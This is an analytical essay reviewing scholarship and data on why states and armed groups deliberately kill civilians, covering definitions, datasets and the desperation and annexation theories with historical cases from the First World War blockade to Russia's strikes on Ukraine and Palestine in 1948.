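# Why armies kill civilians on purpose, and which causes would remain for AI-empowered factions that need no human labour

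## What deliberate killing of civilians means and how it is counted

Political scientists, historians and economists all study the deliberate killing of civilians in war. States and armed groups attack civilians even though the law of armed conflict forbids it and many scholars doubt that it helps anyone to win. Downes (2006), in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, set out to explain why, and traced such attacks in wars between states to two main causes, desperation in long wars and the wish to annex land. Some of the known causes of killing might not apply to AI-empowered factions, which would rely mainly on machines for production and fighting. Such a faction could be a state, a company or an armed group, with people or AI systems in charge.

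The toll is large and poorly known. Downes puts the number of noncombatants who died because of war in the 20th century at between 43 and 54 million. In *Victims of War*, the historian Hew Strachan (2008) objects that this range is vague. He points out that historians know the military losses of the First World War only to the nearest million, and the civilian losses even less precisely.

The usual source for recent years is the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish research group that records organized violence around the world. Uppsala University's announcement of the program's latest figures, *UCDP* (2026), gives about 76,500 deaths from "one-sided violence" (roughly, direct attacks on civilians) in 2025. That is the highest total since 1994, the year of the genocide in Rwanda, and nearly a third of the roughly 244,600 deaths from all organized violence in 2025. *Conflict trends*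 (Rustad, 2026) puts the 2024 total at only 14,200. The increase was mainly due to massacres in a single city, El Fasher in Sudan's Darfur region, after it was captured by the Sudan Founding Alliance, the coalition around the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces.

The perpetrators include both governments and non-state groups. In an interview on Arizona Public Radio (2026), UCDP's Therese Pettersson named the Islamic State and the Rapid Support Forces, as well as the governments of Syria and Tanzania. The victims in Tanzania were protesters after an election, which shows that one-sided violence can occur without a war.

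### Four definitions and a blockade

*Civilian victimization* is Downes's term for a wartime strategy that targets civilians on purpose or uses operations certain to kill many of them. Kinsella (2008), in *Targeting Civilians in War and Killing Civilians*, notes that the concept includes both direct attacks on civilians and strategies that fail to distinguish them from soldiers.

*Mass killing* means the intentional killing of a very large number of noncombatants. How large depends on the study. *Draining the Sea* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay, 2004) sets the threshold at 50,000 deaths within five years.

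The United Nations convention of 1948 defines *genocide* as acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. The acts need not be killings, and the definition sets no minimum number of victims.

The *UCDP One-sided Violence Codebook* (Pettersson 2026) defines one-sided violence as the use of armed force against civilians by a government or a formally organized group that results in at least 25 deaths in a year. It excludes killings of prisoners in government custody. It also defines civilians differently from international law, counting members of parliament, governors and councillors as representatives of the state rather than civilians.

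Britain's blockade of Germany in the First World War fits only some of these definitions. It cut off food, and German civilians died of hunger and of illnesses that hunger made worse. Downes counts it as civilian victimization and uses it as his case study of desperation. It is also a mass killing if deaths from hunger count as intentional killings. It was not genocide, because the British wanted Germany to give in and had no plan to destroy the Germans as a people. It would probably not be one-sided violence even if UCDP's records went back that far. Eck and Hultman (2016), in *Trends in One-sided Violence by Non-state Actors*, describe that category as direct and deliberate killing, and a blockade kills slowly and at a distance. If a militia shoots thirty villagers, that clearly meets the UCDP definition, but far too few people die for it to be a mass killing.

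### Intended deaths, foreseen deaths and accidents

If an air force bombs a workers' district to break the residents' morale, the deaths are intended, because the plan relies on them. If it bombs a railway yard surrounded by houses, the planners may know that hundreds of residents will die and wish that they would not. Those deaths are foreseen but not intended. If a bomb meant for an isolated bridge hits a school because of a faulty map, the deaths are accidental.

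International law treats the three differently. It forbids the first outright and permits the second only if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the military gain. It also forbids attacks that make no distinction between civilians and soldiers. Downes uses a different test. His definition includes operations that will predictably kill large numbers of civilians, so a commander who levels a city to destroy its garrison is victimizing civilians, whatever the commander hoped for. In *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008), Downes excludes the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 invasion of Iraq because he holds that the civilian deaths in both were not the aim.

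In *Tallying Collateral Damage* (2009), a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Charli Carpenter used Downes's data on 100 interstate wars to estimate roughly how many civilian deaths are unintended. She counted all the civilians a state killed in a war as unintended deaths if Downes had found no deliberate targeting by that state. Unintended deaths made up 17 percent of civilian deaths between 1823 and 1900 and 59 percent after 1990. The method is crude, as Carpenter says herself, because it classes all of a state's killings in a war as either deliberate or unintended, while most wars with massacres also have unintended deaths, such as those from stray shells. The post-1990 share also rests on a small number of wars. Still, the estimate is a reason not to treat total civilian deaths as a measure of deliberate killing.

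### Kinds of war and kinds of purpose

Most statistical work starts from the war lists of the Correlates of War project, which sort wars by who is fighting whom. In an interstate war, recognized states fight each other. In a civil war, a state fights an armed group inside its own borders. In a colonial war (the project's terms are "extra-systemic" and "extra-state"), a state fights outside its own territory against an opponent that is not a recognized state.

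As a side effect of this sorting, hundreds of publications used the interstate list and hardly any used the colonial one. MacDonald (2023) argues in *Civilized Barbarism* that this distorted the whole field, and he assembled 193 cases of colonial war from 1816 to 2003 to correct it. Three-quarters of the states in those wars targeted civilians, compared with less than a third of the states in interstate wars. Mass killing was nearly twice as frequent in the colonial wars. If MacDonald is right, theories based only on interstate wars draw on the setting where states attack civilians less often, and they may miss causes that matter more elsewhere.

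Deliberate attacks on civilians also differ in purpose. *Coercive victimization* means harming civilians so that their government or an armed group will give in, as in the blockade of Germany. Coercion can only work on an opponent who cares about the victims or depends on them, and who is still able to surrender. *Eliminationist victimization* means killing or expelling civilians to remove them from a piece of land, which does not depend on any government's reaction. One massacre can serve both purposes, as when killing in one village makes the next village flee and frightens its leaders into submission.

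### What the data sets record

The main data sets differ in what a single row represents, so their percentages cannot be compared directly. One of them comes from *Hysteresis of Targeting Civilians in Armed Conflict* (Lee 2015), which merged three UCDP data sets to measure how much of its violence each army or armed group directs at civilians and how much at other fighters.

| Data | One row | Years | What counts as deliberate killing |
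|---|---|---|---|
| Downes | A state in an interstate war | 1816–2003 | Indiscriminate bombing of cities, starvation blockade or siege, massacre, forced relocation |
| MacDonald | A case of colonial war | 1816–2003 | Several measures, including targeting of civilians and mass killing |
| *Draining the Sea* | A war (147 in all) | 1945–2000 | At least 50,000 intentional deaths within five years |
| Pettersson (UCDP) | A government or armed group in a year | 1989–2025 | At least 25 civilian deaths from one-sided violence |
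| Lee | A government or armed group, over all years or year by year | 1989–2010 | The percentage of deaths that come from one-sided violence |

Economists who study oil and mass killing use yet another unit, one country in one year. Because their data include peaceful years, they can study why killing starts at all, which they could not do with data only on wars.

UCDP builds the rows of its data set from single events, and its method makes the totals cautious. Coders search news reports first, then local media, reports by human rights groups and other specialized sources. For each event they record a low, a best and a high estimate of the dead. Where reports conflict and none is clearly more reliable, they generally take the lower number as the best estimate. A computer then adds up the events for each actor and year. If the best estimates total 24 deaths, the data set shows no one-sided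 violence by that actor in that year.

Many armed actors do not deliberately kill civilians on a scale that UCDP records. Carpenter's *New Statistics on Civilian Targeting* (Duck of Minerva, 2011) reports a study by Michael Spagat and his collaborators, who found that 61 percent of organized actors in armed conflicts between 2002 and 2007 did not target civilians directly. Among those that do, a few account for much of the killing. Eck and Hultman count 184 non-state actors that passed the 25-death threshold at least once between 1989 and 2014, but only 22 of them ever killed more than 1,000 civilians in a single year. In 1996, one rebel force in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo killed about 30,000 of the roughly 35,000 civilians killed by non-state actors worldwide.

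Lee's measure, the Civilian Targeting Index, sets these deaths against the rest of an actor's war:

Civilian Targeting Index = 100 × (deaths from one-sided violence) ÷ (all deaths associated with the actor)

The denominator adds battle deaths and deaths in fighting between non-state groups. An army that kills only in battle scores 0, and a group that attacks only civilians scores 100. The average across 536 actors was about 17. States averaged 21 and non-state groups 16, but the margins of error overlap, and Spagat's team also found no difference between the two. Rwanda's government scored 98, with 511,491 civilians among 519,513 deaths. Of the 56 actors that scored 100, 51 had fewer than 500 deaths attributed to them. A high score therefore does not imply a high death toll, and an actor in a huge conventional war may kill thousands of civilians and still score close to zero.

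Lee also followed 38 actors through conflicts of 15 to 22 years. In her main estimates, a one-point rise in the index was followed by a rise of about half a point the next year, and the effect did not last beyond that. She suggests that long wars lead armies to target civilians because civilians are easier to attack than soldiers. Her data fit that idea but are not a direct test of it. Seven of the 38 actors never targeted civilians on a scale large enough to be recorded during those years.

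### Intent that researchers infer from conduct

Orders to kill civilians seldom reach archives soon after a war, and perpetrators have strong reasons to hide them. Researchers therefore infer intent from what armed forces do. *Trends in armed conflicts*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), acknowledges that intent may be hard to establish and that one-sided violence can be hard to distinguish from indiscriminate violence.

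The rule of inference can change the result. *The uncounted dead*, a 2025 critique of the UCDP data, argues from evidence in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia that the program consistently counts civilian deaths from government air strikes and shelling as battle deaths. It attributes this to cautious coding and to governments' control over information and access. Rustad lists the bombardment of Gaza among the main sources of battle-related deaths in 2025, while the massacre in El Fasher was counted as one-sided violence. Carpenter similarly objects in a post that the battle category mixes lawful collateral damage with illegal indiscriminate attacks. If the critics are right, the data make militias with rifles look worse than air forces, and would be most likely to miss deliberate killing by forces that fight from a distance with machines.

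Downes's coding has the opposite weakness. It treats certain kinds of conduct as proof of intent, but some of them overlap with the causes he wants to test. He counts forced relocation as victimization, though it is also a normal part of annexing land and clearing it of its inhabitants, and he counts sieges, which are also a form of attrition. Some of the association between wars of annexation or attrition and attacks on civilians could therefore come from the definitions. Massacres and the bombing of cities do not overlap in this way, so the problem does not invalidate the coding, but it is a reason to read the case histories alongside the statistics.

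Counts also miss killings that go unreported. Eck and Hultman warn that journalists write less about killings where governments persecute the press, roads are unsafe or the terrain is rough. Scholars also use repression, weak states and rough terrain among the main factors to predict attacks on civilians, so the gaps are not random. UCDP's own researchers have addressed problems with the count in *Organized violence 1989–2024, and the challenges of identifying civilian victims* (Davies, Pettersson and colleagues, 2025) and *The underreported death toll of wars* (Vesco, Randahl and colleagues, 2026). For the second paper, they surveyed the program's coders to estimate how many deaths its figures miss.

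### Wars that nobody assigned at random

Researchers cannot assign long and short wars the way a medical trial assigns a drug to some patients and not others. If states in long wars kill more civilians, the length of the war may be the cause, or mutual hatred may make enemies fight longer and kill more. Killing may also prolong a war, if it convinces the other side that surrender is unsafe. Guerrilla war raises the same difficulty, since fighters may turn to it because the army has already begun to burn villages.

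In *Restraint or Propellant?*, Downes (2007) found that in wars of attrition democracies kill about as many noncombatants as autocracies, and perhaps more. He found no support for the explanation that democracies appear humane simply because they start only wars they can win quickly, and so are rarely tempted to kill civilians. Studies can reduce this selection problem, but not remove it, by comparing similar wars or by using records that show whether the setback came before the decision to kill.

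### The candidate causes

Downes argues that a state in a long and costly war becomes desperate and attacks enemy civilians to force a victory and save its own soldiers. He also argues that a state that means to annex land removes the people who might later rebel there. *Draining the Sea* deals with guerrilla war, in which an army that cannot catch the fighters attacks the population that feeds and hides them.

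An armed force that lacks the information to identify the enemy's helpers is more likely to punish whole villages or ethnic groups. Economic gain can be a motive where income comes from oil or minerals and a group can increase its share by killing its rivals. The value of labour discourages killing, since a ruler who lives off people's work loses something with every worker who dies. Ideology can be a motive if leaders believe that a group is dangerous whatever its members do. Many of the restraints on killing depend on people who can refuse an order, report a crime or withdraw their support.

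## Desperation in long wars of attrition

Most states at war with other states do not attack civilians on purpose, and MacDonald describes the practice in such wars as a last resort. The theory of desperation is meant to explain how leaders come to use it in wars of attrition, in which each side tries to wear the other down and neither can win quickly.

### How leaders become desperate

The process starts when a quick victory fails to come. The front stops moving, or the enemy fights on after defeats that should have ended the war. As casualties mount, leaders fear defeat, or fear that winning will take more lives than they are willing to lose. Downes treats both fears as desperation, so a state can be desperate while it is winning. In 1945, American leaders had no reason to fear defeat by Japan, but they feared heavy casualties in an invasion.

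A blockade or a bombing campaign then has two attractions. It usually costs the attacker fewer soldiers than another offensive, and it might make the enemy give up without a decisive battle. Downes calls this a calculated risk. Leaders know that it may fail, but they choose it because their other options look worse. (Scholars disagree about how often such attacks bring concessions.)

This cause comes from the way the war goes and, as Kinsella notes, has nothing to do with what the state originally wanted from it. If the theory is right, attacks on civilians should begin or get worse after setbacks, and the same state should behave differently in short wars and long ones.

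Downes uses the 1991 Gulf War to test the second prediction. American aircraft bombed the Al-Firdos bunker in Baghdad, which planners believed was a command centre. Families of Iraqi officials were sheltering inside, and 200 to 300 civilians died. American officials then put Baghdad off-limits to air strikes and hit few targets there for the rest of the war. The United States had burned down Japanese cities in 1945, but in 1991 it was winning quickly and could give up targets and still win.

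Much else changed between 1945 and 1991, including the accuracy of bombs and public attitudes to civilian deaths, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a quick victory. But Downes found in his 2007 article that democracies did not appear to kill fewer civilians in more recent wars, so there is reason to doubt that changing attitudes explain the difference. He is also unsure whether American restraint would survive a war against a stronger enemy.

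### What the theory requires of each side

The attacker's leaders must care about their side's losses. They may value their soldiers' lives, fear for their own position or be running out of troops. Kinsella describes the losses that states want to reduce as human, financial or reputational. A ruler who is indifferent to dead soldiers can still become desperate if he runs out of money or weapons, or would be killed if he lost.

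Like all coercion, the strategy also works only if the enemy government cares about its civilians or depends on them. Even an indifferent government may need its people's work or fear a revolt. Strachan argues that the British counted on revolt when they blockaded Germany in the First World War. Their propaganda distinguished the German people from the Kaiser, and they hoped hunger would turn the people against him. The Allies believed that this had happened in 1918 and hoped for the same result when they bombed Germany in 1944, but no revolt brought down Hitler's government.

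Attacks on civilians can also cut the enemy's war production, which helps the attacker even if nobody surrenders. Killing a city's residents is a crude way to do this. Downes cites an estimate that 75 percent of the people in an industrial country, and 66 percent even in industrial cities, do not work in war-related industries. Most victims of a raid on a city will therefore be people whose deaths have little direct effect on the supply of weapons.

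### Statistical tests

Downes tested the theory with his data on interstate wars. For each state in a war, he recorded, as a yes or no, whether it victimized civilians and whether it was fighting a war of attrition. He left out states he judged unable to harm enemy civilians. To compare attrition with rival explanations, he used regression, a method that estimates the link between two things while holding others constant. Attrition and the intention to annex land both made victimization more likely. Kinsella reports that cultural and racial differences between the two sides did not.

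The yes-or-no coding doesn't distinguish a state that caused tens of thousands of deaths from one that caused hundreds of thousands. It is also hard to tell, decades later, whether an army that left civilians alone was unable or unwilling to attack them. A researcher who classes too many such armies as unable removes cases of restraint from the data.

The attacks are also concentrated in the 20th century. MacDonald's breakdown of the same data shows that 51 of 136 states victimized civilians in the interstate wars of that century, compared with only 2 of 35 in those of the 19th. Armies fought long and costly wars before 1900 too, but they had no bombers, and fewer of their enemies depended on imported food. The low figure does not reflect a general reluctance to kill civilians, since 69 percent of states in the colonial wars of the 19th century did so. Desperation seems to lead to attacks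 only where a state can reach the enemy's population without first defeating the army that protects it.

A second team of political scientists tested similar ideas on all interstate wars from 1900 to 2003, using its own data. The team estimated how many civilians each state killed intentionally and what percentage of the war it spent on attrition or fighting guerrillas. States that fought in these ways killed significantly more civilians, as did states in long wars and states with expansive war aims. Regime type and treaties made no measurable difference. The results were consistent when the team left out the two world wars, which include many of the best-known cases.

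The finding on long wars is weaker evidence than it looks, because a longer war gives an army more time to kill civilians. The finding on attrition does not have this problem, because the analysis held the length of the war constant. Long wars and wars of attrition also overlap only partly, with a correlation of 0.37 (1 would be a perfect match). Some states that tried to wear down their enemies lost quickly or made peace early.

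The political scientist Geoffrey Wallace found in 2012 that states also abuse prisoners of war more in wars of attrition and wars for territory. This fits the idea that hard-pressed governments drop their restraints. It also fits a simpler explanation, that long wars make armies crueller without any calculation by their leaders.

The two accounts differ over the role of hatred. According to Kinsella, Downes accepts that enemies come to see each other as barbarous, but thinks this happens as a war becomes more severe, and that leaders then use the image to justify harsher measures. Hugo Slim, a scholar of humanitarian action whose book she reviews alongside his, thinks the image comes first and sets off the violence. Yet Slim also accepts that much of the killing follows from a belief that there is no other way to win. Statistics on whole wars cannot show which came first, but case histories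 can help.

### The blockade of Germany

Britain entered the war in August 1914, when many people expected it to be short. By the end of the year the armies in France and Belgium had dug in along a line from the North Sea to Switzerland, and Britain's small professional army had suffered about 90,000 casualties. In March 1915 the British government announced that it would stop all goods, including food, from entering or leaving Germany. It tightened the blockade over the next two years, as offensives on the Western Front failed with enormous casualties.

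This is the sequence that the theory predicts, but three facts fit less well.

Britain began to restrict Germany's food supply before the stalemate. In August 1914 it gave its navy wide powers to seize food bound for Germany through neutral ports. The government may have foreseen a long war, or it may have used the strongest weapon it had. Desperation therefore explains why the blockade became so severe better than why it began.

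The government, however, presented the March 1915 decision as a reprisal for Germany's announcement, a month earlier, that its submarines would sink merchant ships around the British Isles. It could have acted from both desperation and retaliation, since a government that wants to escalate will welcome a provocation. But the official reason makes it harder to infer the motive from the timing.

The Allies kept their blockade of Germany in place after the armistice of November 1918. They did not let food shipments through until March 1919 and lifted the blockade only in July, after Germany had signed and ratified the peace treaty. With the fighting over, they had no battlefield losses to avoid. They were using hunger to coerce Germany in the peace negotiations, even though they were not desperate.

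There is little direct evidence of what British leaders intended. Downes notes that their memoirs do not mention any aim of starving the German people. He takes this as a reason to look at internal documents and private communications, because politicians seldom speak openly about killing civilians.

Strachan doubts that the blockade did as much as Downes believes. He argues that many of its consequences were indirect and unanticipated. The Germans moved farm workers into the war effort, mismanaged food distribution and misunderstood how the market worked. He also objects that Downes attributes all of Germany's excess civilian deaths, many of them from tuberculosis, to malnutrition. In December 1918 German health officials put deaths from the blockade at about 763,000, and a later study reduced the figure to about 424,000. Strachan adds that the military situation, rather than hunger, led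 the German high command to seek an armistice.

Most of these objections concern the blockade's effects, so they matter less for explaining why leaders chose it. Strachan himself writes that the logic of the blockade was that starvation might lead to revolution. British leaders who reasoned this way must have expected at least some hunger, even if they did not foresee how many people would die. Without that expectation, the blockade would be a much weaker example of deliberate victimization.

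Germany's own campaign against British supplies, which Downes covers in the same chapter, is a clearer example of the timing. Germany limited its submarine attacks in 1915 and 1916, partly to keep the United States out of the war. After the battles of Verdun and the Somme and a winter of severe food shortages, its leaders lifted the limits in February 1917. The navy's chief of staff had promised that Britain would have to make peace within about five months. Germany's leaders went ahead even though they knew this would probably bring the United States into the war.

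### The bombing of German and Japanese cities

In the first months of the Second World War, Britain avoided bombing targets in Germany where civilians were likely to die. It lifted this restriction in May 1940, as the German army was breaking through in France. After France fell, Britain had no army on the continent and no realistic way to put one there. In July Churchill wrote that only a devastating attack by heavy bombers could bring Hitler down.

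British crews soon found that they could not hit factories at night, and they lost too many aircraft in daylight raids. In February 1942 the government directed Bomber Command to attack "the morale of the enemy civil population and in particular, of the industrial workers". According to Downes, the campaign killed 300,000 people, and their deaths were its aim, not a side effect of attacks on military targets. Bomber Command's own losses were heavy, with more than 55,000 men killed, but the leaders who chose the campaign were comparing it with another war in the trenches.

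Downes shows that American bombing in Germany departed far from commanders' claim that they were aiming at military targets. The US Army Air Forces flew seventy raids there that their own records describe as attacks on a "city area". About half of their total effort went into bombing by radar through cloud, which officers knew was little different from British area bombing. Incendiaries made up a large share of the bombs on these radar raids, although they did little damage to the rail yards that were the official targets.

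In Japan the change of policy was more sudden. From November 1944 American B-29 bombers based in the Mariana Islands attacked aircraft factories from high altitude, with poor results because cloud and very strong winds spoiled their aim. In January 1945 the air force replaced their commander with Curtis LeMay. On the night of 9 March he sent around 300 bombers over Tokyo at low altitude with incendiaries. They burned about 16 square miles of the city and killed some 80,000 to 100,000 people. By August the Americans had burned more than sixty other cities.

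During the Tokyo raid, American troops were fighting on Iwo Jima, an island of eight square miles where nearly 7,000 of them died. The US government was preparing to invade Japan in November. No one in Washington expected to lose, and the motive was to win with fewer American deaths. Strachan, who strongly criticizes Downes's account of the blockade, finds his account of Japan more convincing.

Two other explanations compete with this one. The first is institutional interest, which Downes discusses under organization theory. The air force wanted to prove that bombing could win a war, and it had spent a fortune on the B-29. This helps to explain why a new commander felt such pressure to get results, but it does not explain the change in March 1945, because air force officers had wanted to prove their worth since the 1920s. The second is racial hatred of the Japanese, which was intense and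 open and may have made the raids easier to approve. But the Americans also bombed German cities, which suggests that hatred was not necessary.

### Plans that came before the desperation

Critics can point out that militaries had planned some of these attacks long before anyone was desperate. The British Admiralty spent years before 1914 studying how to cut off Germany's trade, including its food imports. In November 1941, three weeks before Pearl Harbor, the US Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, told reporters in confidence that American bombers would set fire to Japan's cities if war came. In 1943 the army built copies of Japanese houses in the Utah desert and tested incendiary bombs on them.

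One reply is that armed forces plan for many things they never do. A plan shows that an attack was possible and that officers had considered it, but not that a government had decided on it. The United States had the incendiaries and the test results by 1943, but still spent the first months of its main bombing campaign against Japan trying to hit factories. Britain had bombers in 1939 and held them back. Both countries had plans ready, and changed their policy after other methods had failed.

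Another reply is that leaders can foresee a long war and attack civilians before the losses arrive. This is reasonable, but if researchers assume foresight behind every early attack, no case could count against the theory, because attacks both before and after heavy losses would fit it. The reply is convincing only where records from the time show that leaders expected a long war with heavy losses.

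Armies sometimes kill civilians early in a war, before attrition sets in. The historians John Horne and Alan Kramer count about 6,500 civilians killed by German troops in Belgium and France in the first months of the First World War, most of them in August 1914, when the German army was advancing fast. The troops believed, mostly wrongly, that civilians were shooting at them, and this fear of guerrillas explains the massacres better than desperation in a long war does.

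*The Logic of Vulnerability and Civilian Victimization* (2020) studies Italy between 1943 and 1945, where German forces and their Italian fascist allies faced both the Allied armies and an insurgency. The occupying forces killed more civilians when the front line was shifting, because they then had less reliable information and less secure supplies. This is compatible with Downes, who expects armies to target civilians when fronts stand still, because the two accounts concern different decisions. A cabinet that orders a blockade is reacting to months of stalemate, while an officer who orders a massacre in a village may be reacting to the danger his unit is in that week. In both cases a force becomes more dangerous to civilians when it is in difficulty.

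### Rebels who lose battles

Rebels also turn on civilians after defeats. Lisa Hultman tested this in *Battle Losses and Rebel Violence* (2007) with monthly data on rebel groups from 2002 to 2004, and found that groups losing on the battlefield killed more civilians. Her explanation is close to Downes's. A group that cannot beat the army can still make the war harder for the government to bear by killing people it has a duty to protect.

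Reed Wood's *From Loss to Looting?* (2014) found a similar pattern but explained it differently. Wood examined the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that began in Uganda, and then a wider set of African insurgencies since the end of the Cold War. Attacks on civilians increased right after costly battles. Wood argues that a group that has just lost men and supplies has to replace them fast, so it robs and coerces the people nearby. The strength of the effect depended on whether the group controlled territory and how it financed itself.

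Hultman's explanation requires the government to care about the victims, or at least to suffer politically when they die. Wood's depends on the rebels needing something that civilians have, such as food or young men who can carry a rifle, regardless of how the government feels. A group with its own secure supplies would still have Hultman's reason to attack civilians after a defeat, but it would lose most of Wood's.

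Zhukov (2026), in *One-Sided Violence in Two-Sided Wars*, asks why one side in a conflict often keeps attacking civilians while the other holds back. In his model, a side keeps attacking civilians if its violence is precise enough to make people cooperate, or if it can do without their cooperation because it has outside recruits or income from natural resources. Battlefield losses play no part in the model, so a side in a comfortable position may attack civilians as persistently as a desperate one, for different reasons.

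### Russia's strikes on Ukraine

In February 2022 Russia tried to take Kyiv within days and failed. In September the Ukrainian army recaptured most of the Kharkiv region, and Russia called up 300,000 reservists. On 8 October an explosion damaged the bridge that connects Russia to Crimea. Two days later Russia fired more than 80 missiles at Ukrainian cities and power facilities, and it kept attacking the power system through the winter.

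The timing fits the theory of desperation well. Russia had attacked civilian areas before, and had bombarded the besieged city of Mariupol in the spring. But the sustained campaign against the national power supply began after Russia's worst defeat of the war up to then, and its obvious use was to pressure the whole population in cold weather.

A commission of inquiry set up by the UN Human Rights Council concluded in March 2023 that Russia's attacks on Ukraine's energy system were disproportionate and might amount to crimes against humanity. In 2024 judges at the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russians over strikes on the power system between October 2022 and March 2023. The four included Sergei Shoigu, the former defence minister, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes were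 aimed at civilian objects and that, where a site did have military value, the expected harm to civilians was clearly excessive. None of the four has stood trial.

Russia rejects the court's jurisdiction and denies targeting civilians, saying that it strikes military sites and the energy facilities that supply Ukraine's army and arms industry. President Putin called the strikes of 10 October a response to the attack on the bridge, and his defence ministry has presented many later strikes as retaliation for Ukrainian attacks on Russian territory. Retaliation may explain the timing of a particular strike, but it does not explain well why the campaign has resumed winter after winter.

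The later course of the war is harder for the theory to explain. From 2024 Russian troops advanced slowly, yet the strikes grew heavier. UN human rights monitors counted more than 2,500 civilians killed in Ukraine in 2025, the highest number since 2022. In January 2026 Kyiv's mayor, Vitali Klitschko, said strikes had left thousands of apartment buildings without heating in severe frost.

Fear of defeat cannot explain this, though fear of the losses needed to win might, since Russia was taking very heavy casualties for small gains. A less dramatic explanation is that Russia had learned to mass-produce long-range drones, so it could attack cheaply enough to continue even if it was not desperate.

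Some of the attacks seem to have aims other than making Ukraine's government give in. Along the Dnipro river, Russian operators have used small drones with cameras to hunt individual people in the streets. The UN commission found in 2025 that these attacks drove residents out of their homes and amounted to the crimes against humanity of murder and forcible transfer. Some of the drone attacks took place in the Kherson region, which Russia claims to have annexed.

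## Annexing territory and removing its inhabitants

Strikes on power stations help Russia only if Ukraine's government or people give in. The drone attacks in Kherson can help Russia even without that, because an army can hold a town more easily once its residents are gone. This kind of removal falls under the second of Downes's two main causes, the wish to annex land.

### Why an annexing army fears the inhabitants

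A state that fights for concessions plans to withdraw its troops after winning them. In 1866 Prussian troops occupied Bohemia, then part of Austria, and left once Austria had agreed to stay out of German affairs. Prussia needed the Bohemians to leave its supply wagons alone for a few weeks, but it did not matter what they would think of Prussian rule in twenty years.

Who lives on a territory matters a great deal to a state that means to keep it. In Downes's account, enemy civilians threaten the attacker's military position at once and may rebel later. They live behind its front line, where they can hide fighters, pass on information and block roads. They are also a political danger, because as long as they live there, they can ask for a vote on who should govern the land, and a neighbouring state can claim it in their name.

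An annexing state targets people for the group they belong to, regardless of what they have done, so even a farmer who has never touched a rifle counts as a possible rebel. Surrender does not protect him either. A government under blockade can end the hunger by giving in, but if it gives in to an annexing state, its people are still on the land and the state still has a reason to remove them.

The attacker, for its part, needs control of the ground, and it must value the land more than the work and taxes of the people it removes. (Settler colonies that wanted land and had little use for local labour are the extreme case.)

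### Rule, assimilate, expel or kill

The attacker can rule the inhabitants without trying to change them, which keeps their taxes and labour but requires a garrison and police for as long as they resent being ruled. The attacker can also try to assimilate them through schools, citizenship and a share in government. This kills few people but takes a generation or more, so it does little to help an army that needs safe supply roads this month.

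Expulsion needs many soldiers for a few weeks and far fewer afterwards, but it later leads to empty fields, foreign condemnation and refugees who may return with weapons. Killing everyone leaves no refugees, but it brings even more condemnation, and people who expect to die whatever they do have every reason to fight. States often mix these policies, ruling one group and expelling another.

Which option looks easiest depends partly on the group's share of the population. A small minority cannot outvote the newcomers or hold much ground, so it is easy to rule. A group that makes up half the population can do both, and a state that holds elections must then share power with it or deny it the vote. If nearly everyone in the territory belongs to the group, expelling them is a huge undertaking. A state is therefore probably most tempted to expel a group whose share falls between these extremes.

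Inhabitants with ties to a hostile neighbouring state are harder to rule, because the neighbour can send them weapons and money. They can also be easier to expel, because the neighbour will often take them in. Where inhabitants have nowhere to go, an attacker that wants them gone can only hold them in camps, deport them to a remote place, or kill them.

Settlers matter because an empty province yields no taxes and has nobody to defend it. They also make expulsion hard to reverse, because they occupy the homes of the people who were expelled. In 1945 Poland took over German land east of the Oder and Neisse rivers, and over the next few years it expelled more than three million Germans. It had people to replace them, including Poles whose home regions the Soviet Union had just annexed.

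An army seldom has enough soldiers to march every family to the border, but it can kill some people to frighten others into leaving. If it kills thirty people in one village and lets the news spread, the next ten villages may empty before it arrives. Once the doctor, the shopkeeper and the young men who stood guard have fled, the families who wanted to stay are less safe, so more of them leave. The attacker can then make the removal permanent by refusing to let anyone return.

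Deaths are therefore a poor measure of this kind of violence. A campaign that kills a few thousand people may remove several hundred thousand, and a data set with a threshold of 50,000 deaths would not record it as a mass killing.

### Early in the war, and from the winning side

Kinsella points out that this cause, unlike desperation, comes from the attacker's original aims in the war. The attacker has no reason to wait for a stalemate, so the violence can begin as soon as its soldiers reach the people it wants to remove.

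In Bosnia, for example, war began in April 1992, and on 12 May the Bosnian Serb assembly adopted a list of war aims. The first was to separate the Serbs from the country's other two peoples, the Bosniaks and the Croats. By the end of the summer Serb forces had taken about two-thirds of Bosnia and had driven Bosniaks and Croats out of much of it. They had far more heavy weapons than their opponents, so they were not acting out of desperation.

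Such killing tends to come early in a war, but its timing depends on when the army gains control of the place. The worst massacre of the Bosnian war came in July 1995, when Serb forces captured Srebrenica, an enclave that had held out for three years, and killed about 8,000 of its men and boys.

This makes the statistics hard to interpret, because military success can be what makes removal possible. Suppose two states both intend to annex a province and remove its people. One breaks through the enemy's lines and does so, while the other gets stuck at the border and never reaches the inhabitants. In the data, removal would be associated with victory even though it did not help the first state win.

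The same two states can also distort estimates of how strongly annexation leads to victimization. A researcher who records both states' aims correctly will understate the link, because the stuck army counts as an annexer that spared civilians. Inferring aims from what an army did after it won leaves the stuck army out and so overstates the link.

Documents that predate the advance can show what leaders wanted before they knew its outcome. Researchers can also find evidence by comparing how the same army treated different groups in land it took at about the same time.

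### Palestine, 1947 to 1949

The annexation chapter of Downes's book is about the founding of Israel. In November 1947 the United Nations voted to divide Palestine, then under British rule, into a Jewish state and an Arab one. Jewish leaders accepted the plan, Arab leaders rejected it, and fighting began the day after the vote.

The proposed Jewish state had every condition that makes removing inhabitants tempting. It would have contained roughly 500,000 Jews and at least 400,000 Arabs. The neighbouring Arab states were hostile to it, and refugees could reach them on foot. Hundreds of thousands of Jews in Europe and the Middle East were ready to move in.

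For the first four months the Haganah, the main Jewish militia, was mostly on the defensive, and by late March 1948 Arab fighters had cut the road to Jerusalem. In April the Haganah went on the offensive under Plan D, which allowed commanders to destroy villages they could not control permanently and to expel the inhabitants of villages that resisted. On 9 April two smaller militias, the Irgun and Lehi, killed at least 100 people in the village of Deir Yassin. Reports of the massacre, often exaggerated, spread quickly and made people elsewhere more willing to flee.

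By mid-May, when Arab armies invaded, between 250,000 and 300,000 Palestinians had left. In July Israeli troops expelled at least 50,000 more from the towns of Lydda and Ramle. The new government refused to let the refugees return and housed many Jewish immigrants in the homes they had left. When the war ended, Israel held 78 percent of Palestine, and about 150,000 Arabs remained in the territory it held.

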